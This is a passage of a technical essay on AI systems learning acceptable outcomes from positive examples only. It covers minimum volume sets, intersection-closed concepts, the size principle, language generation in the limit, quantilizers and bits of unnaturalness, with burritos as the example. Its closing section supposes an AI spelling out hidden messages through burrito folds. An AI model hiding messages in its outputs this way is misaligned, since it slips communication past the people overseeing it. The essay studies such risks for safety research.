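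The constants in the proof are much larger than 1. If the best ball holds 90% of the examples and the ellipsoid may lose a twentieth of those, the proven bound is better than the coarse balls' factor of 2^d only above about 7,000 features. The guarantee is therefore of little use for the burrito example, though the algorithm may do far better than the proof guarantees.

A polynomial-time algorithm can also be very slow. Gao and colleagues give a version that outputs a ball. It tries a grid of centres in the few widest directions and uses the average in the rest. It does about as well as coresets and takes on the order of n⁴ · d^3.5 steps. For 1,000 examples with 100 features, that is 10^19 steps, or about 300 years at a billion steps per second.

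### Learning the shape as well

A ball has the same width along every feature, so measuring salt in milligrams instead of grams can change which ball is smallest. An ellipsoid avoids this problem because it can stretch with the units. This is one reason statisticians like Rousseeuw's minimum volume ellipsoid estimator, which uses the smallest ellipsoid around part of a data set. It also tolerates the largest possible fraction of outliers before its answer becomes meaningless.

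As with balls, enclosing every point is tractable. If the ellipsoid is centred at the origin, it consists of the points x with xᵀQx ≤ 1 for some matrix Q, and the task is to

maximise log det Q subject to aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1 for every example aᵢ.

This is a convex problem, and standard software for semidefinite programming can solve it.

With a quota below 1, even approximating the smallest ellipsoid's volume within a fixed factor is NP-hard. If enough points to meet the quota lie on a flat surface, a flat ellipsoid in that surface contains them and has zero volume. Any multiple of zero is zero, so any such approximation algorithm would also have to output zero. The algorithm could therefore be used to determine whether such a surface exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

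Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, avoid the problem by competing only with ellipsoids whose longest axis is at most K times the shortest. Suppose such an ellipsoid leaves out a share m of the examples. For any t between 0 and 1, their algorithm efficiently finds an ellipsoid that leaves out at most c·m/t, for some constant c, and has

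Γ ≤ (4K)^(2t(1+1/d)).

A smaller t gives a smaller region but loses more examples.

The algorithm starts by computing the smallest ellipsoid that contains all of the examples. This computation also gives each example a weight, which measures how much the example contributes to the ellipsoid's size. The weights add up to d, and only examples on the boundary have nonzero weights. The algorithm then removes examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and repeats with those that remain.

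Outliers are the examples outside the best ellipsoid. While they have at least a share t of the total weight, at least a share t of the removed examples are outliers on average, so removing about m/t examples would eliminate all the outliers. Once they have less than that share of the weight, the ellipsoid is fairly small. For example, suppose 100 examples determine a 100-dimensional ellipsoid and ten of them are outliers. Stretching the best ellipsoid to reach each outlier multiplies its volume by about K, so reaching all ten multiplies it by about K^10 rather than K^100. The full proof also has to show that a small amount of outlier weight, spread over many directions, cannot increase the volume by more than this.

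If K = 10, d = 100, m = 0.01 and t = 0.1, the guarantee gives a Γ of 2.1, or a volume factor of about 2 × 10^32. This factor is enormous, but the smallest ball around such an ellipsoid can be 10^99 times as large as the ellipsoid. The loss of examples is a more immediate problem, because even if c is only 1, the share left out rises from 1% to 10%. With a quota of 0.9 and the same t, the algorithm could leave out every example. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when people trust nearly all of the approvals.

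### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

P ≠ NP has been neither proved nor refuted. In October 2026 OpenAI published its AI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The hypothesis held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that disproving it would not establish that P equals NP. A problem can take less than exponential time but still more than polynomial time.

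Other hardness results rest on the small set expansion hypothesis, which Raghavendra and Steurer proposed in 2010. Under this hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can always tell apart two kinds of large network in which everyone has the same number of links. In the first kind, some group containing a certain small share of the people keeps nearly all its links within the group. In the second, every group of roughly that size sends nearly all its links outside.

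Gao and colleagues show that, if the hypothesis is true, finding a ball of nearly the best radius is intractable in general, even if the ball has to hold only a hundredth as many examples as the best ball. Their algorithm for ellipsoids is allowed to miss some examples, so a fair comparison between outputting balls and ellipsoids depends on this result and not just on P ≠ NP. In the later paper, they use the same hypothesis to show that Γ has to grow as some power of K if the algorithm may leave out only slightly more than the share m.

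The small set expansion hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately. An OpenAI model proved that conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) reported in October in *The Mathocalypse*. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the computer-checked version covers the full statement. The proof makes the hypothesis somewhat more plausible, because disproving the conjecture would have refuted the hypothesis too. But the hypothesis itself remains unproven, and *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a November paper on networks, still had to assume it.

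Even if the hypothesis is false, finding a nearly smallest ball that holds the full quota is NP-hard, and so is approximating the smallest ellipsoid with no limit on K. But in that case there might be an efficient way to find a nearly smallest ball that misses a few more of the examples, which would be good enough for most purposes.

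## When the smallest region excludes unacceptable outcomes

Scott and Nowak's theorem limits how much probability a learned region misses and how large the region is. A region can meet both limits and still contain poisoned burritos. Whether it does depends on the true concept T, the set of all acceptable outcomes. A false acceptance is an outcome inside the region but outside T.

Suppose first that people never approve an unacceptable outcome. P then assigns no probability to outcomes outside T, so its density there is zero. The exact minimum volume set contains only outcomes whose density reaches a positive threshold, so it lies in T, apart from a set of zero volume.

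A region learned from a sample has a weaker guarantee. It has probability at least α − 2φ, all of which comes from the part inside T, so that part is at least as large as the minimum volume set for α − 2φ. The rest of the region may be unacceptable. For example, suppose approved outcomes are spread evenly over a volume of 100, α is 0.9 and φ is 0.05. The learned region may have a volume of 90, of which only 80 has to be acceptable. The remaining 10 could include deadly outcomes, which may occupy a much smaller volume.

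More data lowers that remainder but cannot bring it to zero. If 1,000 approved burritos weigh between 400 and 500 grams, small gaps still remain between neighbouring weights. The burritos in a gap might all be fine or all be unsafe, and the examples would be the same in both cases. Any guarantee against false acceptances therefore needs an assumption about which shapes T can have.

### Concepts closed under intersection

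Suppose the learner has a class of candidate concepts and T is one of them. Each example rules out the candidates that do not contain it. The surviving candidates form the version space, and the closure of the examples is the set of outcomes that all the survivors contain. T contains every example, so it always survives. The closure therefore lies inside T and has no false acceptances, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues explain in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026). This holds for any number of examples and any P that produces only acceptable outcomes.

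A class is intersection-closed if the closure always belongs to it. The closure is then a candidate that fits the examples and lies inside every other candidate that fits them. It therefore has the lowest volume under every reference measure μ, so there is no need to choose a particular measure.

In 1987, the computer scientist Balas Natarajan considered learners that must choose a concept from a given class and may never accept anything wrongly. He proved that they can succeed exactly when the class is intersection-closed and has a finite VC dimension. Success means that some fixed number of examples is enough for every T in the class and every P. If the learner also sees rejected examples, the class doesn't have to be intersection-closed, according to *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025). It only needs a finite VC dimension and a least candidate for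 every labelled sample.

Intervals, boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and lists of requirements that must all hold are intersection-closed. The class of all sets with at most k points is also intersection-closed (*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, 2015). In that class, the closure contains only the examples, so it is safe but useless for making anything new.

Balls are not intersection-closed, because the intersection of two balls can be a lens. As a result, the smallest ball around the examples can contain unacceptable outcomes even if T is a ball. Suppose T is a disc of radius 1 and the learner has seen two outcomes on its edge, at distance 1 from each other. The smallest disc around them extends to about 1.37 from the centre of T, so part of it lies outside T.

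The smallest pair of intervals containing the examples can also include unacceptable outcomes. Suppose acceptable weights run from 100 to 290 grams and from 310 to 500, and the examples weigh 120, 280, 320 and 480 grams. A pair that left out the gap between 280 and 320 would contain only acceptable weights, but the smallest pair leaves out one of the two 160-gram gaps instead, so it includes the unacceptable weights between 290 and 310.

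### How many examples a box needs

Suppose T is a box, so an outcome is acceptable if each of its d features lies between a lower and an upper limit. The learner finds the lowest and highest value of each feature among the examples and accepts any outcome within all these ranges. Every example lies in T, so no range extends past the true limits, and the learned box B lies inside T.

B can leave out acceptable outcomes only near the faces of T. The following argument bounds the probability of the omitted outcomes, assuming for simplicity that P is smooth.

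1. T has 2d faces. At each face, cut off a slab of T just thick enough to hold a probability of ε/(2d).
2. If every slab contains an example, B reaches into every slab. Everything in T that B leaves out then lies in the slabs, which together hold a probability of at most ε.
3. A given slab contains none of the n examples with probability (1 − ε/(2d))ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nε/(2d)). The chance that at least one slab is empty is therefore at most 2d · e^(−nε/(2d)).
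4. That chance is at most δ if n ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ).

With weight and salt as the only features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 40 × ln 80, which rounds up to 176 examples. The last column of the table shows how much of T would fall outside B on average if approvals were spread evenly across T.

| Features | Examples needed | Average share left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 176 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1,199 | 1.7% |
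| 100 | 16,589 | 1.2% |

So the bound is conservative, at least for this P. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) cites a sharper result for every intersection-closed class with VC dimension V, where the closure needs on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. No method can improve on that order.

If five approved examples are drawn uniformly from T, B covers on average 44% of T when there are two features and less than 2% when there are ten. B contains no false acceptances even then, so more data makes it more useful without changing its safety.

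The guarantee also holds if the box only has to contain 90% of the examples. The smallest such box is also the smallest box around the examples it contains, so it lies inside T too. If the features include the amounts of a hundred toxins, and none of these toxins occurs in the examples, then every outcome in B has exactly zero of each. Someone still has to make sure that the features include each toxin.

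### When the true concept is outside the class

In practice, the limit on one feature often depends on the value of another. A large burrito can hold more salt than a small one before it becomes inedible, so the acceptable combinations of weight and salt do not form a box.

Suppose the acceptable outcomes form a ring between two circles of radius 1 and 2. As examples accumulate, the smallest box around them approaches a square with sides of length 4. About 41% of that square is unacceptable, with roughly half of the unacceptable area in the corners and half in the hole. More data makes this worse, because the box grows as examples are added. In ten dimensions, even if T is a ball with no hole, only about one part in 400 of the smallest box containing it is acceptable.

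One remedy is to allow more candidate shapes. If every convex set is a candidate, the closure is the convex hull of the examples, which removes the corners of the square but keeps the hole. The hull is safe whenever T is convex, but it may be nearly useless. If T is a disc and all the approved outcomes lie on its edge, the hull of any number of examples contains no other point of the edge, so it excludes every new approved outcome. Ben-David and colleagues describe the general condition, which dates from the 1980s. A learner that may choose sets outside its class can succeed exactly when the class of all finite intersections of candidates has a finite VC dimension. Half-planes fail this condition because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides.

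If the learner allows every set, T is a candidate, but the closure shrinks to the examples themselves. A larger class is more likely to contain T but leaves the AI with less that it can safely do. Changing the class doesn't help if an inspector approves even one bad outcome. T doesn't contain that outcome, so T drops out of the version space and the closure may extend beyond T.

Some methods tolerate a few false acceptances. Natarajan conjectured that if a learner must pick a set from its class, the class must contain the intersections of its sets, even when occasional errors are allowed. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this. In their counterexample, T is either {1}, {2}, or a set {1, 2, i} for some i of 3 or more. If the learner has seen many 1s and many 2s but nothing else, T must contain a third number, but the learner can't determine which. If it picks i at random from a thousand possibilities,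 it has at most a one in a thousand chance of accepting any particular wrong number.

That counts as success by the usual measure, but the learned concept nearly always contains one wrong number. An AI looking for the accepted outcome that takes the least effort might choose that number. The AI would do better to use the closure, {1, 2}, since there is no safety reason to stay within the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, show that for some enormous outcome spaces the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a learner that stays within its class needs to make random choices. The axioms can settle this question when all the outcomes can be listed in a sequence.

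Another approach makes an assumption about which outcomes will come up. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) let the learner draw extra, unlabelled outcomes from a reference distribution D. They assume that no set of outcomes is much more common in real use than under D. In the simplest version, every set is at most 1/σ times as probable in real use as under D, for a known constant σ. For example, if half of D consists of outcomes from real use, σ is 1/2, so a region that wrongly accepts 0.1% of outcomes under D wrongly accepts at most 0.2% in real use.

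With this assumption, every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable, including half-planes. The reference distribution plays much the same role as μ. But the guarantee only limits how often false acceptances occur, and an AI that searches for outcomes itself can produce rare ones often.

### Accepting only what every candidate contains

A learner that uses the closure accepts an outcome only if every concept that fits the data contains it. In an intersection-closed class, choosing the smallest concept that fits is therefore the same rule as accepting only the outcomes that all fitting concepts contain.

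Taylor and colleagues discussed agreement in their 2016 agenda as part of a separate problem, inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted systems that detect when the training data don't settle how to classify a case, and then ask a person. They retell a story about a US Army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its pictures were in sunshine and all the American ones were under clouds, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A system that kept both "type of tank" and "brightness" as candidates would detect a conflict between them when shown an American tank in sunshine. An AI that acts only on unambiguous positives would not act on such a case.

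"Knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, turns this into a procedure. The learner answers only if all its plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. If the person's answers are always correct, each one rules out at least one hypothesis, because the hypotheses disagreed. A learner with N hypotheses therefore asks at most N − 1 questions, and it never makes a mistake if one of the hypotheses is right.

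Yudkowsky's number puzzle shows how much a learner can gain by asking a question. The four readings are nested, from smallest to largest: the bare list, the primes from 3 to 19, the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and all odd numbers. At first only 3, 5, 13 and 19 are safe, because only they fit all four readings. If the learner asks about 7 and the person says yes, the bare list is ruled out. The other three readings all contain 7, 11 and 17, so that one answer makes all three numbers safe. If the person then says no to 9, only the primes remain.

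But suppose the person had wanted the primes from 3 to 19 except 11. None of the four readings matches this, and after the answer about 7 the learner would accept 11 without asking. Taylor and colleagues regard the assumption that one of the hypotheses is correct as a serious limitation. A version of the procedure partly relaxes this assumption, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

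If the set of all outcomes is one of the candidate concepts, positive examples alone can never show that an outcome is unacceptable, because every positive example is consistent with that candidate. A cautious AI that cannot ask a person has to treat every outcome the examples leave undecided as unacceptable.

### The size principle

Requiring all the candidates to agree lets a far-fetched candidate rule out an outcome as easily as a plausible one. The learner could instead weight the candidates by their probability, but then it matters how the examples arose.

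Suppose someone draws n examples independently and uniformly from the concept G. Each has a density of 1/μ(G), so the probability density of the whole sample is 1/μ(G)ⁿ if G contains all the examples and zero otherwise. By Bayes's rule,

probability of G given the examples ∝ (prior probability of G) / μ(G)ⁿ.

If one concept is twice as large as another, each example halves the larger concept's relative probability, so ten examples reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Statisticians and psychologists call this the size principle.

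The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used the preference for smaller sets in his doctoral thesis to explain how people learn concepts from a few positive examples. Murphy's *Bayesian concept learning* (2006) summarizes the work. People who hear that 16 belongs to an unknown concept have only a vague idea which other numbers do. Once they also hear 8, 2 and 64, they settle on the powers of two, although all four numbers are also even. Up to 100 there are six powers of two and 50 even numbers, so the four examples favour the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. They favour "powers of two except 32" by a further factor of about two, and only a low prior probability can rule it out.

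The principle gives a definite answer to Yudkowsky's puzzle once someone supplies prior probabilities. The priors in the table are made up, and the possible numbers again run from 0 to 99.

| Reading | Size | Prior | After seeing 3 | After 3, 5, 13 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 50% | 13.9% | 0.06% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 30% | 46.4% | 35.3% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19.99% | 39.7% | 64.3% |
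| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The probability that 7 belongs is the sum of the probabilities of the readings that contain it, which is 99.7%. For 9 it is 35%. An AI that requires a probability of at least 99% would use 7, 11 and 17 but not 9 or 15. If twenty draws had produced only the same four numbers, the bare list would be about 36 times as probable as the primes, and the AI would stop using 7.

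Taking logarithms turns the formula into a score, ln(prior) − n · ln μ(G). Like Turner's loss function, the score penalizes volume, but the number of examples, n, sets the weight of the penalty. As with the quota, the units don't matter.

If all concepts have equal priors, the most probable one is the smallest that fits the examples. Murphy notes that this smallest concept can only grow or stay the same as examples arrive, whereas a learner that averages over all concepts starts with broad guesses and narrows them. The smallest concept is therefore the more cautious choice at the start, when a mistake is most likely.

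This assumes that the examples were drawn from the concept. If someone picked numbers without regard to the concept and then labelled them, every concept that fits the labels explains them equally well. In Murphy's illustration, a learner with equal priors would give equal weight to the powers of two, the even numbers and all numbers up to 100. Only the last of these contains 87, so the learner would keep giving 87 a one-in-three chance of belonging to the concept, however many powers of two it saw.

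Taylor considered this approach for burritos in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* and called uniform sampling from a simple set of good burritos an "overly strong sampling assumption". Suppose any weight from 100 to 900 grams is acceptable, but cooks nearly always stay between 400 and 500. If the AI assumes uniform sampling, fifty examples in the narrower range favour that range over the true one by 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, to 1. The AI would be nearly certain of a false concept, though at least the concept would be too narrow rather than too broad.

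The assumption gives little protection against dangerous outcomes that take up little volume, so only the prior can exclude them. If a concept is expanded by a ten-thousandth of its volume to include some poisoned burritos, it loses only about 10% of its likelihood after 1,000 examples. Taylor raised the related problem that very orderly arrangements of atoms take up little of the space of possible burritos, so a concept can include them with little loss of likelihood.

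### Producing new examples without knowing the concept

A line of work that Mark Gold began in 1967 assumes nothing about how the examples arise. An adversary chooses a language from an infinite list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, where a language is any infinite set of strings or, equivalently, of numbers. The adversary then reveals the language's members one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After every example, the learner guesses a language from the list. It identifies the language in the limit if its guess is always right from some point on.

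Gold showed that this is impossible for many lists, and Dana Angluin later characterized the exceptions. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof for a simple list. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and "all integers from −k up", for each k. The adversary reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from −1 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −2 up", then does the same with −3, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the answer is "all integers", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

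If the learner instead settles on "all integers" or "all odd numbers" and the true concept is narrower, no positive example will correct the error.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require less of the learner. It only has to produce new members of the language, and from some point on each of them has to be valid. This is easy with the list above. After seeing 5, the learner knows that 6, 7 and 8 belong because they are in the closure, meaning that every candidate that contains 5 also contains them.

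For a finite list of languages, the closure is enough, and one can calculate in advance how many examples the learner needs. Suppose one language consists of the positive odd numbers plus 2, 4 and 6, and another consists of the positive even numbers plus 1 and 3. They share five numbers, so after six different examples only one language fits.

For an infinite list, the closure may contain nothing beyond the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can still succeed for every list. At each step, it considers more candidates than before, going through them in order and marking each one that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits. The marked languages are nested, and the learner draws from the last one. Once the examples have ruled out every earlier candidate that does not contain the true language, the true language stays marked. Any marked language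 later in the list lies inside it, so the learner's outputs eventually become valid.

This is a much weaker safety guarantee than the closure. There is no general limit on how many invalid outputs the learner produces first, and it can't tell when it has produced the last one. An AI that might poison someone before then needs the closure, even if that leaves it with nothing to make.

### Validity against breadth

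The learner's last marked language may keep shrinking, so the learner may end up producing only a small fraction of the valid outputs. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give the example of a generator that has to produce positive integers and only ever produces powers of 10.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that if no learner can identify the languages on a list in the limit, no generator can learn to produce only valid strings and still be able to produce every unseen member of the language. The result covers every generator for which a computer can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including all systems that write text one token at a time. A generator that also receives examples of invalid strings can achieve both for every list.

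A goal that people set once and never revise faces a stricter limit. Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator stable if it eventually stops changing. For the same lists, no stable generator of this kind can remain valid while missing only finitely many members of the language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, 2024) extends the comparison to other definitions of breadth and finds that many become equally hard to satisfy when the generator must be stable.

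A generator that may keep changing can cover a good part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, rank the language's members by importance and measure what share of the top n the generator produces before the adversary reveals them. Their first method guaranteed an eighth in the long run, and they later raised this to a half. A deterministic generator can't do better, because an adversary can reveal every second member first. Cai and colleagues showed that random choices raise the share to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary fixes its order in advance.

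A generator that covers half of a language overall can still miss large parts of it. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) place the strings at points in space and require good coverage in every box that contains enough of the language. For some lists of languages, any generator that is eventually valid must have close to zero coverage in some large boxes. If the points lie on a line, one generator can do as well as possible for every language on the list. In two or more dimensions, doing as well as possible for one language can mean doing worse for another, so someone has to decide which languages matter most.

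Allowing a few invalid outputs sometimes helps a generator achieve breadth. According to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), a generator often cannot achieve breadth quickly enough if all its outputs must be valid, but it can if it is allowed rare errors. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes lists for which a higher error rate does not increase breadth.

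## What an optimiser finds inside the region

Suppose an AI knows the exact minimum volume set for its approved examples. It still has to pick one outcome from the set. If it picks the one that scores best on something else, such as cheapness, that outcome may resemble none of the examples.

For example, suppose each burrito is described by 100 features, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose also that the features of approved burritos are independent and each follows the normal distribution N(0,1). The density of P then depends only on the distance from the centre, where every feature is average, so each level set is a ball. A sample's squared distance from the centre follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, so it is below 118.5 with probability 0.9. The minimum volume set for α = 0.9 is therefore a ball of radius √118.5 ≈ 10.9.

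The centre has the highest density, but about nine in ten samples lie between 8.8 and 11.1 away from it, and the chance that a sample lies within 5 is about 10^−15. A ball with half the radius has only 2^−100 of the volume, so the area near the centre contains almost no probability despite its high density.

A high probability density doesn't guarantee that a burrito is good to eat, though a perfectly average one may be fine. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* suggested choosing burritos that are simple to describe given good recipes, which means those with high probability. The reply was that most of the information in a burrito describes the random thermal arrangement of its atoms, so under almost any distribution the simplest burritos would be small, cold and crystalline.

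Suppose the first feature is salt and the AI searches the ball for the saltiest burrito. It will pick the point with a first coordinate of 10.9 and zeros everywhere else. The saltiest of a million samples would reach only about 4.8, and the chance that a single sample reaches 10.9 is about 7 × 10^−28. An ordinary burrito deviates a little in every feature, and its squared deviations add up to about 100. The ball limits only that total, so the AI can put all of it into salt.

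Maximising any weighted sum of the features causes the same problem. If the AI maximises the unweighted sum of all 100, it makes each feature 1.09 standard deviations higher than average. No single feature is then unusual, but a sum that high is as rare as a salt level 10.9 standard deviations above average.

Comparing the salty burrito with individual examples would hardly help, because two samples are typically about 14.1 apart and the salty burrito is about 14.8 from a typical sample. The centre is only about 10 from a typical sample, so it is closer to the examples than they are to each other. A smaller Hausdorff error would not help either, because the region in this example has no error.

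### The typical set

Information theorists use the typical set to describe what samples usually look like. The surprise of an outcome x is −ln f(x), where f is the density, so rarer outcomes have more surprise. The average surprise of a sample is the entropy of P. The typical set contains the outcomes whose surprise per feature is within some tolerance of the entropy per feature. When there are enough features, and they are independent and follow the same distribution, this set holds nearly all the probability.

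A minimum volume set has only an upper limit on surprise, while a typical set also has a lower one. For the burritos, surprise is a constant plus half the squared distance from the centre, so the typical set is a shell. The shell between distances 8.8 and 11.1 from the centre holds 90% of samples.

The shell has almost seven times the volume of the ball. Its hole contains about 4% of samples but less than a billionth of the ball's volume, so filling the hole gains probability with by far the least added volume. Without those samples, the shell needs a larger outer radius to contain the same probability, and in 100 dimensions a slightly larger radius adds a lot of volume.

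Using the typical set would stop the AI from choosing the centre but not from searching for salt, because the shell contains the point with a first coordinate of 11.1 and zeros elsewhere, which is even saltier than the previous result.

One could also test whether the 100 values, taken together, look like draws from a normal distribution. The salty burrito would fail, and salt could then reach only about 2.5, the usual maximum of 100 draws. But suppose the score is the sum of the first 50 features minus the sum of the other 50. The AI can take an ordinary-looking set of values, assign the positive ones to the first group and the negative ones to the second, and score about 80. That is eight standard deviations above average, and a random sample scores that high less than once in 10^15 tries. Someone could test for this too, but like the list of poisons, such tests block only the searches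 that somebody has already thought of.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Random samples from P pass nearly all such tests, because nobody selected them for what the tests overlook. This suggests limiting how an AI chooses outcomes as well as which ones it may choose.

Taylor proposed a way to measure this. Let P(x) be the probability that outcome x arises naturally, and let Q(x) be the probability that the AI produces it. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) compares the two. The AI's bits of unnaturalness are

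k = max log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)),

where the maximum is over all outcomes. An AI with k bits makes no outcome more than 2^k times as likely as it would naturally be.

Suppose c(x) is the harm that x causes, which can be zero but not negative. The AI's expected harm is the sum of Q(x)c(x) over all outcomes. Since Q(x) is never more than 2^k · P(x), we have

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ 2^k · Σ P(x)c(x) = 2^k · E_P[c].

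The expected harm is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be if outcomes arose naturally. If one ordinary burrito in a billion is deadly, an AI with 10 bits makes a deadly one at most about once in a million. The bound holds for every possible c, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance.

If an AI samples from P and keeps only outcomes in the region G, each of those outcomes becomes at most 1/α times as likely as before. With α = 0.9, expected harm rises by at most 11%, which corresponds to 0.15 bits. If the region's true probability is only 0.8 because of estimation error, expected harm rises by at most 25%.

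An AI could also draw uniformly from G, giving it density 1/μ(G) throughout G. If G is a level set with threshold λ, the density of P there is at least λ, so the ratio of the AI's density to P's is at most 1/(λμ(G)). For the ball in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 38, or 5.3 bits. Uniform draws land near the surface of the ball, but in random directions, so each feature has a standard deviation of about 1.08 and the burritos look ordinary.

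This second bound depends on the region being correct. If a learned region includes outcomes that never occur under P, a uniform draw may land on one, and the ratio there is infinite. Sampling from P within the region avoids that problem, but the AI then needs a good model of P.

No bound applies to an AI that picks the single best point, because it puts all its probability on one outcome and a smooth P gives that outcome probability zero. Harm might be confined to a tiny neighbourhood of that point, in which case the AI would always cause it even though natural outcomes almost never do. The table compares the search for salt with uniform sampling from the same region.

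| Features | Radius of the region | Chance that a sample is as salty as the best point | Most that uniform sampling can multiply harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.003% | 11 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 7 × 10^−28 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 32.5 | 3 × 10^−232 | 125 |

With one feature, the best point is still a fairly ordinary burrito. As more features are added, the search finds outcomes that would practically never arise, but uniform sampling remains fairly safe.

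### Limited search

People usually want an AI to do better than a random sample. It can do so without maximising, for example by drawing N outcomes from P and keeping the best. The AI can choose only from the N outcomes it draws, so no outcome becomes more than N times as likely as it is under P. For the best of 1,000, that limit is about 10 bits. Finding a burrito with a salt score of 10.9 this way would take more than 10^27 draws, or about 90 bits. Bits of unnaturalness therefore roughly measure optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system selects for a high score.

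Taylor's quantilizer is a cleaner version of the same idea. It sorts the outcomes by utility, the score the AI is trying to raise, then picks one at random from the top share q, with probabilities proportional to P. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the original distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

| Method | Average salt score | Most that it can multiply harm |
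|---|---|---|
| Sample from P | 0 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |
| Best point in the region | 10.9 | no limit |

No other method gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same guarantee. To limit harm to 1/q times the natural level for every c, the AI must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. If an outcome had a larger ratio, a c that counts only that outcome would break the limit. The AI then maximises its expected score by giving the highest-scoring outcomes the full ratio of 1/q until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

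Sampling from P within a minimum volume set is a kind of quantilization, with q equal to α and the density as the score. An AI can also quantilize within the region, which multiplies harm by at most 1/(αq), or about 11 when α is 0.9 and q is 0.1. This guarantee is slightly weaker than with no region, but the AI never produces the rarest tenth of outcomes, where few examples show what is acceptable.

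Quantilization may also avoid an objection to AIs that aim only for a good enough result. Such an AI might build a second AI that maximises, because that is an effective way to get one. But if people rarely build maximisers while doing the task, a quantilizer is unlikely to build one either. MIRI points out that this depends heavily on how one specifies the original distribution.

### When the limit is too strict or too loose

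Many harmless changes have a high unnaturalness score. Taylor observed that every new method of making burritos produces burritos that used to be unlikely, so an AI that must stay natural could be paralysed. For instance, a machine might make burritos with the same averages as before but half the standard deviation in each of 100 independent features. The density at the centre would then be twice the natural density for each feature, which gives 100 bits of unnaturalness. That is more than the 90 bits it takes to reach the absurdly salty burrito by sampling, although customers would probably only notice that the new burritos were more consistent. Taylor saw no clear way to decide which departures are safe.

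The opposite problem arises when the AI can produce few of the natural outcomes. Let F be the feasible set, the outcomes it can produce. If the AI samples from P but keeps only outcomes in both F and the region G, its unnaturalness is −log₂ P(F∩G), which is about 30 bits when the overlap has a probability of one in a billion. Every burrito the AI makes is still inside G, so a membership test does not detect the problem.

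In Taylor's extreme case, a factory can print only burritos containing tiny machines that carry a hostile AI. Her hypothetical learner gives every arrangement of atoms some probability, however small, so keeping only the feasible burritos guarantees that the result is one of these. Taylor and colleagues also imagined a less extreme case, a screwdriver factory that lacks the exact shades of paint in the examples. Its screwdrivers may all be harmless, but their unnaturalness could also be very high.

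In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, the feasible set does not overlap with P once the extra carbon-14 has faded, so the unnaturalness is infinite. Armstrong supposed that someone then gives the AI more options to reduce it. If these include the burritos full of carbon-filtering machines, the measured unnaturalness falls.

Taylor objected that these burritos would still be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but replied that they are "not ruled out", while all normal burritos are ruled out. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

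Taylor's objection seems right if unnaturalness has a fixed limit. An AI limited to 10 bits would make neither kind of burrito, and people could investigate why. The danger comes from treating a high score as a reason to widen the feasible set.

### Repetition and butterfly effects

The bits of unnaturalness add up when an AI makes many independent choices. A thousand burritos sampled from within the region have 0.15 bits each but 152 bits together, so some combinations can become about 10^46 times as likely. If the harms from each burrito add together, expected harm still rises by at most 11%. But some harms depend on the combination. Suppose cooks fold half of all burritos to the left and half to the right. An AI could use the folds to spell out a message, with at most one bit of unnaturalness per burrito. Taylor worried that many burritos could reveal most of the distribution the AI was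 using, and that this distribution might contain dangerous messages.

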